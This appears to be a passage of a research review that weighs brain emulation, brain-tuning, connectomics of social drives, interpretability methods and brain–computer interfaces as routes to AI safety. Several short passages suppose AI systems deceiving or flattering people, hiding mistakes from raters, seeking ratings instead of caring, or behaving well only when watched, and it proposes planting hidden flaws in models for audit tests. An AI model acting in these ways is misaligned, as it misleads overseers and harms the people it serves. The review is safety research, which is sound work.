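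It is also unclear why the method works. The more a network relied on medium-sized detail, which people also use to recognise objects, the more robust it was (correlation 0.98). But when Shao and colleagues trained networks directly to rely on that detail, the networks became easier to fool. Training them to use only coarse detail helped slightly. The researchers suspect that the cause is how the brain arranges categories relative to one another. If they are right, developers might eventually copy that arrangement without the scans.

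Across a wider range of networks, similarity to the brain is a poor guide to robustness. Hoak and colleagues tested 118 vision models and found that their average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, while ordinary engineering benchmarks explained up to 27%. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports that co-training with electroencephalography (EEG) data improved robustness consistently, but only to a limited extent. EEG records electrical activity through the scalp and is much cheaper than fMRI.

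Adversarial training alone may also provide some of the same benefit. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks respond to small image changes in a more brain-like way than standard networks do. But according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), robust networks don't necessarily categorize images as people do, so brain data might still help with that.

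### Language models and brain scans

Results for language models matter more than results for image classifiers, because attacks on image classifiers are not the main worry about advanced AI. Most of the recent work uses fMRI, in a method called brain-tuning. Researchers take a model already trained on speech, video or text and train it a little further to predict scans of people who heard, watched or read the same material.

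*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) tuned two speech models, with 90 million parameters each, on brain scans of three people who each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The tuned models needed only a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity as well as the original models did, and with all the data they predicted it up to 50% better. They also improved at recognising speech sounds and types of sentence. But with enough scans they only matched a speech model trained on the internal activity of Llama 2, an ordinary language model, so another AI model could replace the brain scans for these tasks.

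*The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a safety question. The researchers tuned an audio-video model on brain scans of six people who had each watched about 28 hours of the sitcom *Friends*, using only data from a region that helps people judge what others intend and feel. The model became significantly better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even after the researchers removed every clip from *Friends*. It didn't get better at recognising emotions in YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. That failure is discouraging because supporters of brain data hope it will help models in unfamiliar situations, though a test of one small model isn't conclusive.

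Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, approached the question from the other side by making language models *less* like brains. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with a billion parameters. The brain data included about 40 minutes of scans from each of eight people as they read a chapter of *Harry Potter*. For ordinary brain-tuning, their objective was

total loss = 0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain loss

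where the brain loss falls as the correlation between predicted and real scans rises. For the less brain-like models, they reversed the brain part of the training signal, so that the models lost information that would help predict the scans. Control models went through the same process with the scans in the wrong order.

The less brain-like models did worse overall than the controls on more than 200 language tests, even though they predicted text about as well. Brain-tuned models did better than the controls in every setting. They also did better than the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings, but did worse in some.

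Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is important for language ability. But brain activity during reading depends on grammar and meaning, so removing everything that predicts it from a model would probably remove some grammar and meaning too. The result shows that models and brains share useful information, but it is much weaker evidence about whether scans contain anything that a good language model lacks.

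Mineault and colleagues describe the attempt most relevant to safety so far, in which researchers tuned large language models on fMRI scans of people making moral decisions. The researchers found no benefit, but they may have had too little data. Mineault and colleagues think useful tuning would require at least tens of hours of recording from each person, and ideally hundreds.

Many other projects have different aims. *RABBiT* (2026) and *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) use tuning to predict brain activity better. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) uses EEG to estimate whether someone likes a generated image and adjusts the next one, mainly to help people who have difficulty speaking or moving. Brain-tuning has improved models' abilities in language, speech and sarcasm, but none of the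 positive results is for a safety property of a current large model.

### Training on what people do

Researchers can also train models on people's choices, which are much easier to collect than brain data. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that they trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on a dataset called Psych-101. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that this dataset contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. In this kind of training, the model receives the instructions and a record of the experiment so far, but its loss depends only on how well it predicts what the person did next.

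Centaur predicts people's choices better than both the original Llama and psychologists' existing models, including on some tasks outside its training data (summarised in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, 2026). So behavioural data has already changed a model far larger than the brain-tuned ones described above. The data also covers far more people than any scanning project could.

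Critics doubt that Centaur explains much about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. As in the earlier example of the lost wallets, a model could predict what people do without sharing their motives.

Making a model more human-like doesn't always make it safer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, consistently makes models behave less like people. Some of the human traits it removes are biases. Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so training a finished assistant to be more human-like could undo some of that work. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports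 that even harmless extra training can weaken these safeguards. A team that tunes a model on brain scans should therefore check whether the model has become less safe.

Behavioural data has a better record on moral decisions than brain scans do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) trained language models on 3,960 examples of people deciding which patient should receive a kidney. This small, cheap dataset made the models' choices much more like people's and taught the models to express indecision, which none of them had done before. The experiment differs from the fMRI study in too many ways for a direct comparison.

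### What brain data would have to add

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) argues that brain recordings might contain information that no amount of text or behaviour could supply. Everything a person writes or chooses comes from their brain activity, but most of that activity never shows up in what they do. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, proposes using recordings where developers now rely on human ratings and on examples of human reasoning. The proposal is theoretical, and Donoso says researchers have barely explored this approach for higher-level thinking.

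However, a recording captures only a small part of the brain's activity, at low resolution, and that part might mostly duplicate what the person would have said anyway.

Cost makes this harder. Mineault and colleagues use 10 bits a second as a benchmark, because that is roughly the most information people convey through many kinds of behaviour. Speech manages about 39. The best implants in their survey reach about 13, and fMRI reaches about 7. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour in a scanner costs $700 and an hour of an online volunteer's time costs $20. Behaviour would then supply

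(10 ÷ 7) × (700 ÷ 20) = 50

times as much information per dollar. Even that comparison flatters fMRI, because researchers measured its rate by decoding things such as words and pictures, which they could have recorded directly.

Brain data is most useful for training where behaviour alone can't show what the model needs to learn. Mineault and colleagues suggest using it for fast intuitive reactions, moral judgements that people find hard to explain, and cases where someone's motives don't match their actions, such as flattery or deceit. Recordings are also hardest to interpret in these cases. To train a model to distinguish sincere from insincere praise, researchers would first need recordings of both and a reliable way to tell which was which.

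### Timing and likely use

This research could be done quickly. Moussa and Toneva tuned each model in about six hours on two graphics processors, using public data. A serious test on existing recordings might take a year. In the earlier illustration, which assumes a 10% yearly chance of transformative AI and a two-year adoption lag, the results would have a 73% chance of being in time. Collecting a large new dataset of people making moral and social decisions would probably take about three years, which would lower the chance to 59%.

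Developers could also easily try training on brain data, since it requires only an extra dataset and an extra term in the loss. But they have little reason to do so yet, because the best evidence is for small image classifiers, where a good defence already exists, and the language results are for models that are tiny by current standards.

### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers need to compare training on brain data with spending the same budget on the best ordinary defence. The budget has to cover scanning people as well as computing. They could start with vision, by training one network with adversarial training alone and another with adversarial training plus brain scans, on the same total budget, then testing both with AutoAttack.

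The more important version would use a current large language model with public weights. Four copies would get the same amount of money:

| Copy | How to spend the money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All of it on the best existing safety training | Sets the standard to beat |
| Brain | Part on brain recordings, the rest on the same safety training | Tests the method |
| Behaviour | The same part on choices and ratings by people given the same material | Shows whether cheaper data would do |
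| Shuffled | As for the brain copy, but with recordings matched to the wrong material | Shows whether the brain signal matters |

People outside the project should write the safety tests and keep them secret until training is over. The tests should include attempts to talk the model into breaking its rules, pressure to lie or flatter, and situations unlike anything in the training data. Safety scores can change noticeably when only the random starting point of training differs, so the researchers would have to train each copy several times.

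Brain data would be worth funding on a large scale if the brain copy were clearly safer than both the ordinary copy and the behaviour copy. If the behaviour copy did just as well, funders should pay for more surveys and experiments instead. The vision test should come first because it is cheap and brain data has its best record in vision. If brain scans add nothing to adversarial training even for image classifiers, spending millions of dollars on scans for language models would be hard to justify.

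## Mapping the circuits behind drives and social instincts

Steven Byrnes wants researchers to understand in detail how the brain makes people care about each other. AI developers could then use the answer when they design an AI system's motives. On this view, the most useful early output of emulation research would be an account of innate drives such as compassion and the wish for approval. Training on brain recordings, by contrast, is meant to copy something useful from the brain without anyone having to understand it.

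### A learning system and a steering system

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, builds its picture of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by genes. It makes pain feel bad and makes food feel good to a hungry animal. It therefore works much like a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training.

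Social drives are hard to explain this way. Suppose someone feels pleased to hear that a colleague admires them. The steering subsystem produces the pleasure, but it contains no concept of a colleague, and genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent that concept.

Byrnes thinks the brain solves this by learning to predict its own innate reactions. In fear of spiders, for example, a crude detector in the brainstem reacts to small, skittering things. Other neurons, probably mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to come just before that reaction. Eventually the word "spider" can trigger that reaction.

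With people, the process starts with innate detectors for faces, voices and so on. When one of them fires, Byrnes suggests, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that comes to mind in that moment is probably one it associates with the other person, such as stress if they look stressed. The steering subsystem can then react to that feeling. In simplified form,

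social reward = how pleased the other person seems × friend or enemy × how important the encounter feels

The middle term is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so a friend's pain feels bad and an enemy's can feel good. The same circuit would also explain the wish for approval. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. *Social drives 1* (2025) gives names to the four resulting rewards:

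| | The other person's feelings in general | Their feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy | Approval |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude | Provocation |

*Social drives 2* (2025) traces a lot of human behaviour, including pride, taking credit and following norms, to the approval reward. People can also trigger it by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, which may be why they often behave well when nobody is watching.

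Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and the learned predictions, but he calls the compassion circuit speculative and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. The theory is still changing. In June 2026 he added a notice to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, telling readers that very little of it was still worth reading.

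### Why a map would help

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that researchers should work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce social drives before anyone works out how the cortex learns. Otherwise, developers might build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about people. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists are tackling these problems in the wrong order. According to *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), almost none of the people working on both neuroscience and AI are studying the reward function.

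Byrnes thinks a wiring map could show a lot about drives, because the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits that each do a specific job in their own way. He doesn't expect it to show much about how the cortex learns. Researchers have studied few of the circuits for drives closely. They know a lot about the ones for hunger because obesity gave them a reason to study them, but they have had less reason to study the ones for friendship.

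Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, told Patel that neuroscientists lack even basic facts, such as how many kinds of steering signal there are (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, 2025). Learning them one experiment at a time is very slow. He also thinks an AI could become highly capable with far fewer innate drives than it would need for human-like ethics. If he is right, a map of the drives would mostly help safety, although developers might also copy a drive such as curiosity to make their systems more capable.

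Andrew Payne made a similar case at the 2024 Foresight workshop. Rao reports that Payne listed finding the circuits for social instincts as one of three ways wiring maps could help with AI safety, and that he thought results could come within a decade.

Marblestone and Payne have since proposed a five-year, $150 million programme to map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a tree shrew (which is territorial) and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Differences between the brains might show which circuits go with which social behaviours. But with only one brain from most of the species, some differences might be specific to the individual animal.

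### From a map to a reward function

Suppose a team wants to find the circuit for compassion. It would have to do roughly the following:

1. Find neurons that detect other members of the species, for example in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain.
2. Use the wiring map to see where those neurons send their signals. Byrnes suggests treating every group of cells on the receiving end as a candidate for the signal that another animal is present.
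3. Narrow the list using cell types and connections. A good candidate would also receive signals from areas that learn to predict feelings, and would affect the neurons that carry reward.
4. Switch the candidates on and off in living animals, and see whether the animals become more or less willing to help each other.
5. Write down what triggers the reward, what makes it stronger and what turns it off.
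6. Build an equivalent for an AI system and test what the system learns to want.

The map does most of step 2 and part of step 3, and the rest takes experiments.

Step 6 is also a research problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch many videos of people, then searching inside it for the concepts it has formed of human emotions. Developers would label those concepts and connect them to the reward. This would be easier with a detailed model of how human emotions work, but he says getting one might take a complete human connectome and a huge amount of work to interpret it.

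### What neuroscientists know so far

In 2023 several teams published atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,000 types. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone points to one by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory predicts this, because a region full of specialised innate circuits should need more kinds of cell than one that mostly learns. But the atlases don't show what the cells do.

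Studies of particular circuits show more directly that the hypothalamus produces some social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse has company again. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit that combines an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating.

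Behavioural experiments show how strong these drives can be. In a test described in The Transmitter's *Social reward*, one particularly motivated mouse poked its nose into a hole 350 times in an hour for the chance to meet a playmate.

Rodents also help each other. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, 23 of 30 rats learned to open a tube and free a trapped cagemate. Only 5 of 40 learned to open a tube that was empty or held a toy. A 2014 follow-up found that rats free only those they feel friendly towards, which fits the friend-or-enemy term in Byrnes's circuit.

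The social drives with the best circuit evidence are wanting company and wanting to mate. An animal can want company without caring how its companion feels. Compassion is the drive that matters most for AI safety, but the evidence for a compassion circuit is still mostly behavioural.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

When a rat frees its cagemate, we can't tell from the behaviour what it found rewarding. Byrnes himself notes that rats might simply like hearing the squeaks of a happy rat. In an AI system, the difference could be enormous:

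| What the rat might find rewarding | What a powerful AI might do for the same reward |
|---|---|
| The other rat feels better | Help people who are suffering |
| The distress calls stop | Silence people who complain |
| It gets some company | Keep people nearby whether they like it or not |

Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

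leads to the same best behaviour as the old reward. Here Φ can be any function that gives each situation a value, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The two rewards look different but recommend the same actions even in a new environment. The rewards in the table are more dangerous, because they agree in the cage and could disagree almost everywhere else.

A wiring map could help distinguish between the explanations for why the rat helps. If the reward neurons got their main input directly from areas that process sound, the explanation based on distress calls would look more likely. But several inputs might contribute, and the map wouldn't show how much each one mattered. The team would also need experiments, such as blocking the calls to see whether the rat still helped.

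Mineault and colleagues list three ways to infer a brain's goals. Researchers can train artificial networks on different goals and see which network ends up most like the brain, work backwards from an animal's choices to the rewards that would explain them, or compare related species.

Songbirds provide one of the clearest successes so far. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, dopamine neurons in its brain signal whether each note was closer to the older bird's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Researchers could work this out because they already knew what the bird was trying to do and could measure how close it got on every note, but nobody can measure kindness that well.

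### From mice to people

Mice may not have the drives that matter most. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He also found no clear evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, so rats may have only part of the proposed circuit, or a simpler mechanism.

A circuit that helps animals bond can also make them hostile to outsiders. The Transmitter reports that oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, strengthens friendships between prairie voles by prompting them to drive outsiders away. Developers who copied a bonding circuit would need to know whether they were also copying this hostility.

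People may also learn much of what they find rewarding. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) explores the role of social learning and of conditioned reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding because it has often come before another reward. If these matter a great deal, even a perfect map of the innate circuits would only partly explain what people find rewarding.

### Whether the drives would make an AI safe

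An AI system with human social drives could still have far more power than any human. Byrnes thinks an AI with only the sympathy reward might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin, because it would want people to feel good but wouldn't care what they wanted. The approval reward should counteract this by making the AI value honesty and respect people's preferences. But an AI that wants approval might get it through flattery or brainwashing.

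He also worries that people behave well partly because they might get caught, which a very powerful AI wouldn't have to fear. He thinks some forms of pride in one's own honesty would survive a great imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly. In the discussion under *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he says he is strongly concerned that the approval reward won't work on AGI.

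Developers could remove spite by making the friend-or-enemy term always positive. But Byrnes's circuit uses the brain's own feelings to recognise other people's, so an AI that never felt spite might be worse at recognising it. He suggests that developers may have to include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the AI to recognise it.

Researchers can study some of these problems without a map. They could give the proposed rewards to small AI agents in a simulated world, then vary the agents' power and see whether they still treated others well. If the agents became manipulative whenever they could get away with it, finding the real circuit would look much less useful.

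### Whether it applies to language models

Byrnes designed this plan for AI that learns in a brain-like way. Marblestone says in Asterisk that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to tell us about AI safety. Today's systems differ from it in several ways:

| | Brain, on Byrnes's account | Today's language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Experience, with innate rewards acting from birth | Mostly human writing, before any training by reward |
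| How a reward gets attached to a concept | Neurons learn to predict innate reactions | Developers can describe the concept in words |
| When learning happens | Throughout life | Mostly before release |

A language model already has a detailed concept of kindness before developers start training it with rewards, and they can use another model to score how kind an answer is. They therefore don't need to copy the brain's way of connecting rewards to concepts, which is the most original part of Byrnes's theory.

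A model may still seek high ratings instead of caring about people. Marblestone and Payne compare such a model to a sociopath who can pass as cooperative. A circuit map might suggest better rewards, such as ones that depend on how a person feels instead of what they say. But nobody has shown that a reward like this would change a pretrained model the way it changes a child, who hasn't first been trained on a large body of human writing.

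The proposal looks much weaker for today's systems than for brain-like AI. It would become more relevant if developers relied less on human text and more on reinforcement learning, or built systems that kept learning after release. Byrnes expects AI to move in that direction because he doesn't think language models will reach general intelligence, though their recent progress counts against that view.

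Some developers, including Astera, are trying to build brain-like AI anyway. Astera employs Byrnes and is an obvious potential user of his research, but he says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that not all of his colleagues who are building brain-like AI share his view of the danger. Marblestone told Patel that he had tried to get AI companies to fund this kind of neuroscience seven or eight years earlier and found little interest.

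### What a targeted map would need

The mouse hypothalamus is roughly 10 cubic millimetres, about the size of a region that teams can probably map by 2031. At the rates given earlier, the imaging, tracing and proofreading would cost about $25–40 million.

The team would also need to label neuropeptides, the small signalling molecules that many hypothalamic neurons use, and their receptors. The learned predictors in Byrnes's theory are mostly outside the hypothalamus, in areas such as the amygdala, so the team would have to trace their connections to the hypothalamus separately or map a much larger volume.

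Marblestone and Payne want to map whole brains, which would include these connections. They plan to map a pilot volume of 10 cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse brain by the end of the second. The published pilot of Payne's barcoding method covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, so the team would have to scale up 1,000-fold in one year and another 50-fold in the next, which seems very unlikely. The tree shrew would be harder still, because its brain is roughly seven times the size of a mouse's.

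A more realistic plan for the hypothalamus might allow five years for the map, three for finding and testing circuits in living mice, one for trying the result in AI systems, and two for adoption. This 11-year project would have a 31% chance of finishing in time if transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, as in the earlier illustration, and a 9% chance if the yearly chance is 20%.

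Those figures may be too pessimistic for the cases where the map would matter. If language models stall and developers have to invent something more like a brain, transformative AI will probably take longer, which gives neuroscience more time. Suppose there is a 25% chance of this, and in that case transformative AI has only a 5% chance of arriving each year. The project would then have a 57% chance of being in time, and about a 14% chance overall of being both relevant and in time. Using the 10% yearly rate whether or not language models stall would lower that overall chance to about 8%.

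Marblestone has a similar view. He told Patel that this research isn't very useful if AI transforms the world within a couple of years, but that he expects that to take closer to ten. He thinks the work could be practical in that time with a large effort costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

He would like to map the human steering subsystem too. The human hypothalamus is about 4 cubic centimetres and the brainstem about 30, together nearly the volume of 70 mouse brains. Mapping them would cost about $2 billion, even at the $30 million per mouse brain that Marblestone and Payne hope for. Mapping just 1 cubic centimetre of human brain is likely to take until the 2040s, so researchers who want results sooner will have to rely on mice and other small animals.

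## Analysis methods and brain–computer interfaces

Emulation research also produces tools. The two most often proposed for AI safety are brain–computer interfaces and methods for analyzing large networks of neurons. Early versions of both exist. The doubts are about how much they would add to safety and whether funding emulation is a sensible way to get them.

### Techniques that both fields use

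Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model to work out how it produces its answers. Mineault and colleagues describe two main ways this could make AI safer. Researchers could audit a model for problems that ordinary tests miss, for example by finding out whether a false answer came from ignorance or deception. They could also correct a problem by changing the part of the model that causes it.

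Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains, and many of the methods match:

| Technique | In a brain | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve | Vary a stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and plot a neuron's response | Vary the input and plot a unit's response |
| Ablation | Silence or destroy some neurons and see which abilities suffer | Switch off some units and do the same |
| Stimulation | Drive neurons with current or light | Add a pattern to the model's activity and see how its output changes |
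| Decoding | Work out from a scan what someone is seeing | Train a simple "probe" to read a fact from the model's activity |
| Sparse coding | Describe activity as a sum of a few basic patterns | Do the same with a sparse autoencoder |

Some of these methods are almost the same but have different names. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls probes essentially equivalent to an established way of analysing brain scans.

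Sparse coding became important because most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so studying one unit at a time explains little. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe natural images using as few active elements as possible. The elements it learned resembled the edge detectors in the visual cortex. A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to a model's internal activity, *x*. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, and approximates the activity as

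x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* is zero or a positive number that gives the pattern's strength. In a simple version, training minimises

(approximation error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, so most are zero at any moment. The features are usually easier to understand than single units. Anthropic amplified one feature to make a version of Claude that kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge.

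*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) used several of these techniques to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. It found ten features that track how many characters the line already contains. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. Their tuning curves resemble those of place cells, neurons that fire when a mouse is in a particular location. Removing the activity that tracks the count had a large effect only where a line break came next, and replacing it with the activity for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

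The team had first tried probes and another standard method without much success, because the team was looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. So sparse autoencoders, a technique with roots in neuroscience, did find something that other methods had missed, but they were already a standard AI tool by then. The case may also be unusually tidy. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same kind of code in four other tasks and found it only where the model could work out the quantity locally from individual tokens.

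### Whether neuroscience has more to offer

Mineault and colleagues think that AI interpretability may already have absorbed many of the insights from neuroscience, and that transfer from AI to neuroscience is underexplored. Neuroscientists designed many of their methods to cope with noisy recordings of a small share of the neurons, whereas AI researchers can read every connection and every unit's activity, and repeat an experiment exactly.

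Recent work mostly supports this verdict. Neuroscientists often find the brain regions behind an ability with a localizer, which compares activity during two tasks that differ mainly in whether they require that ability. An earlier study used a localizer to find a "language network" in AI models, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that the localizer may simply have picked out outlier neurons. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested localizers for maths and for reasoning about other people's beliefs in 16 models (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, 2025). Switching off the units they found did no more damage than switching off random ones. Switching off the maths units even harmed social reasoning more than switching off the social units did.

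Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had much more success with attribution patching, a method from AI interpretability. They gave six models pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, and estimated each neuron's importance as

change in the neuron's activity × sensitivity of the answer to that activity

They did this for 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, categories that correspond to separate networks in the human brain. Disrupting the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same category by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% for tasks in different categories. The researchers got the idea of looking for this separation from neuroscience, but they found it with an AI method.

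The best recent candidate for a borrowed method that found something new is the synergy measure in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). Synergy is information that two parts carry together but neither carries alone, as two eyes together reveal depth. In several language models, synergy was highest in the middle layers, and disturbing the most synergistic parts harmed maths performance most. Interpretability researchers already thought that the middle layers did most of the high-level processing, but the synergy measure also identified which parts to train. Reinforcement learning improved a model's maths more when it changed only the most synergistic half of one type of component. This helps developers build stronger models, but it doesn't obviously help anyone check whether a model is safe.

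Neuroscientists who work with AI often aim to make it more capable. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses in AI that neuroscience could help fix: it deals poorly with the physical world, it learns in ways that produce brittle systems, and it uses energy and data inefficiently. Less brittle systems might also be safer, but none of the three is about understanding what a model is doing.

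Two papers, neither of which needed an emulation project, show that AI researchers are also starting to use methods the roadmap said they had neglected. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) borrows from the study of how brain activity changes over time, treating a model's layers as successive moments. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) extends the approach by estimating the directions in which activity changes from layer to layer.

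Neuroscience may be more useful as a source of warnings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden silencing had also upset other circuits, which made the region look more essential than it was. Language models have a related problem, because later parts can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Hu and colleagues also stress that a network doesn't necessarily use the information researchers can decode from it. An auditor who found a pattern that seemed to indicate deception would therefore need to know whether the model's behaviour depended on it.

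Measurement choices can mislead researchers too. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models for parallels with the brain. With a standard method, larger models seemed easier to steer by adding a concept to their activity. Correcting any one of three measurement choices, such as the use of raw units that meant different things in different models, made the trend disappear. They conclude that the field has many findings but lacks comparable measurements and good controls.

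Human patients might provide an independent check on claims about language models. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes testing such claims against more than a century of evidence on how brain damage affects language. However, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damaged models differ a lot from patients in how often symptoms occur and which ones occur together. A claim could therefore fail the check just because the model isn't organised like a brain.

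### Whether these methods need emulation research

Almost none of these methods came from attempts to emulate a brain. Scientists developed tuning curves, localizers and sparse coding to study how brains work. Much of the work specific to emulation has gone into recovering wiring diagrams, which AI researchers already have for their own models. Connectomics might still offer new ways to find circuits in a complete diagram, and the roadmap lists this among the approaches that AI researchers have rarely tried.

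Emulation researchers may gain more from AI interpretability than they contribute to it. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses features from AI models to explain brain activity, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies interpretability methods to programs that turn brain activity into speech. Such work could speed up neuroscience, but it helps AI safety only if the resulting neuroscience is useful for safety.

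Analysis methods do very well on readiness and uptake because they are mostly software and developers such as Anthropic already use them. But the safety benefit from more emulation research looks small, and stronger AI may soon invent better methods.

A blind test could change that judgement. One team would plant hidden flaws in a large current model, such as a tendency to lie about one subject. Two other teams would look for the flaws with the best standard tools, and one of them would also use a method from connectomics. If the team using the connectomics method reliably found more of the flaws, the method would be worth funding. The test might take only a few months.

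### What brain–computer interfaces can do now

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes an implant called the N1 that records brain activity through 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, about one electrode for every 84 million neurons. Software translates the activity behind an intended movement into computer commands.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects Neuralink's own figures from January 2026. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second, and several implant recipients have reached that range. One exceeded 10 bits a second in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

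This result is valuable for someone who is paralysed, but it only brings them to about the speed of an ordinary typist. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, or roughly 150 words a minute. That is nearly four times as fast as the implant on either measure, so a healthy supervisor would communicate faster by speaking into a microphone.

Few people have an implant. Neuralink reported 21 participants in late January 2026 and more than 30 in November, when US regulators let it start a pivotal trial, which is meant to support an application for approval. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that people with the nerve disease ALS may be eligible, and that the company hasn't said how large the trial will be or when it will end. Musk had promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital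 Review's *Elon Musk*, but the number of participants seems to have grown by only one or two a month.

### Three proposed safety uses

A brain–computer interface that reads intended movements might help people keep up with the AI systems they supervise, but it wouldn't speed up reading and thinking, which take most of a supervisor's time. Suppose someone spends ten minutes checking a piece of AI work and then writes a 50-word comment. Typing the comment at 40 words a minute takes 75 seconds, and dictating it takes 20. An interface that conveyed it instantly would save only 20 seconds compared with dictation.

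**Richer feedback for training.** Brain signals can provide this feedback without surgery. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce an involuntary signal that EEG can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses such signals as rewards for robots. It notes that earlier systems often treated them as a yes or no, and that many needed calibrating for each user. Other researchers use fNIRS, which shines light through the scalp to track blood oxygen and is less disrupted by movement than EEG. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) relates fNIRS signals to how well an AI agent performs, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) trains robots on a small set of prerecorded signals.

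Donoso suggests recording EEG while people rate a language model's answers, and expects this to raise the cost only slightly. Eye tracking could show which part of an answer someone was reacting to. That would be more informative than a single rating for the whole answer, though a rater could also highlight the bad sentence.

Brain signals are most useful when someone notices a problem but doesn't report it, perhaps because they are tired or the answer flatters them. The signals can't help when the person doesn't notice the problem, which is the main difficulty in supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Training a model on these signals could also teach it to hide its mistakes better so that people don't react to them.

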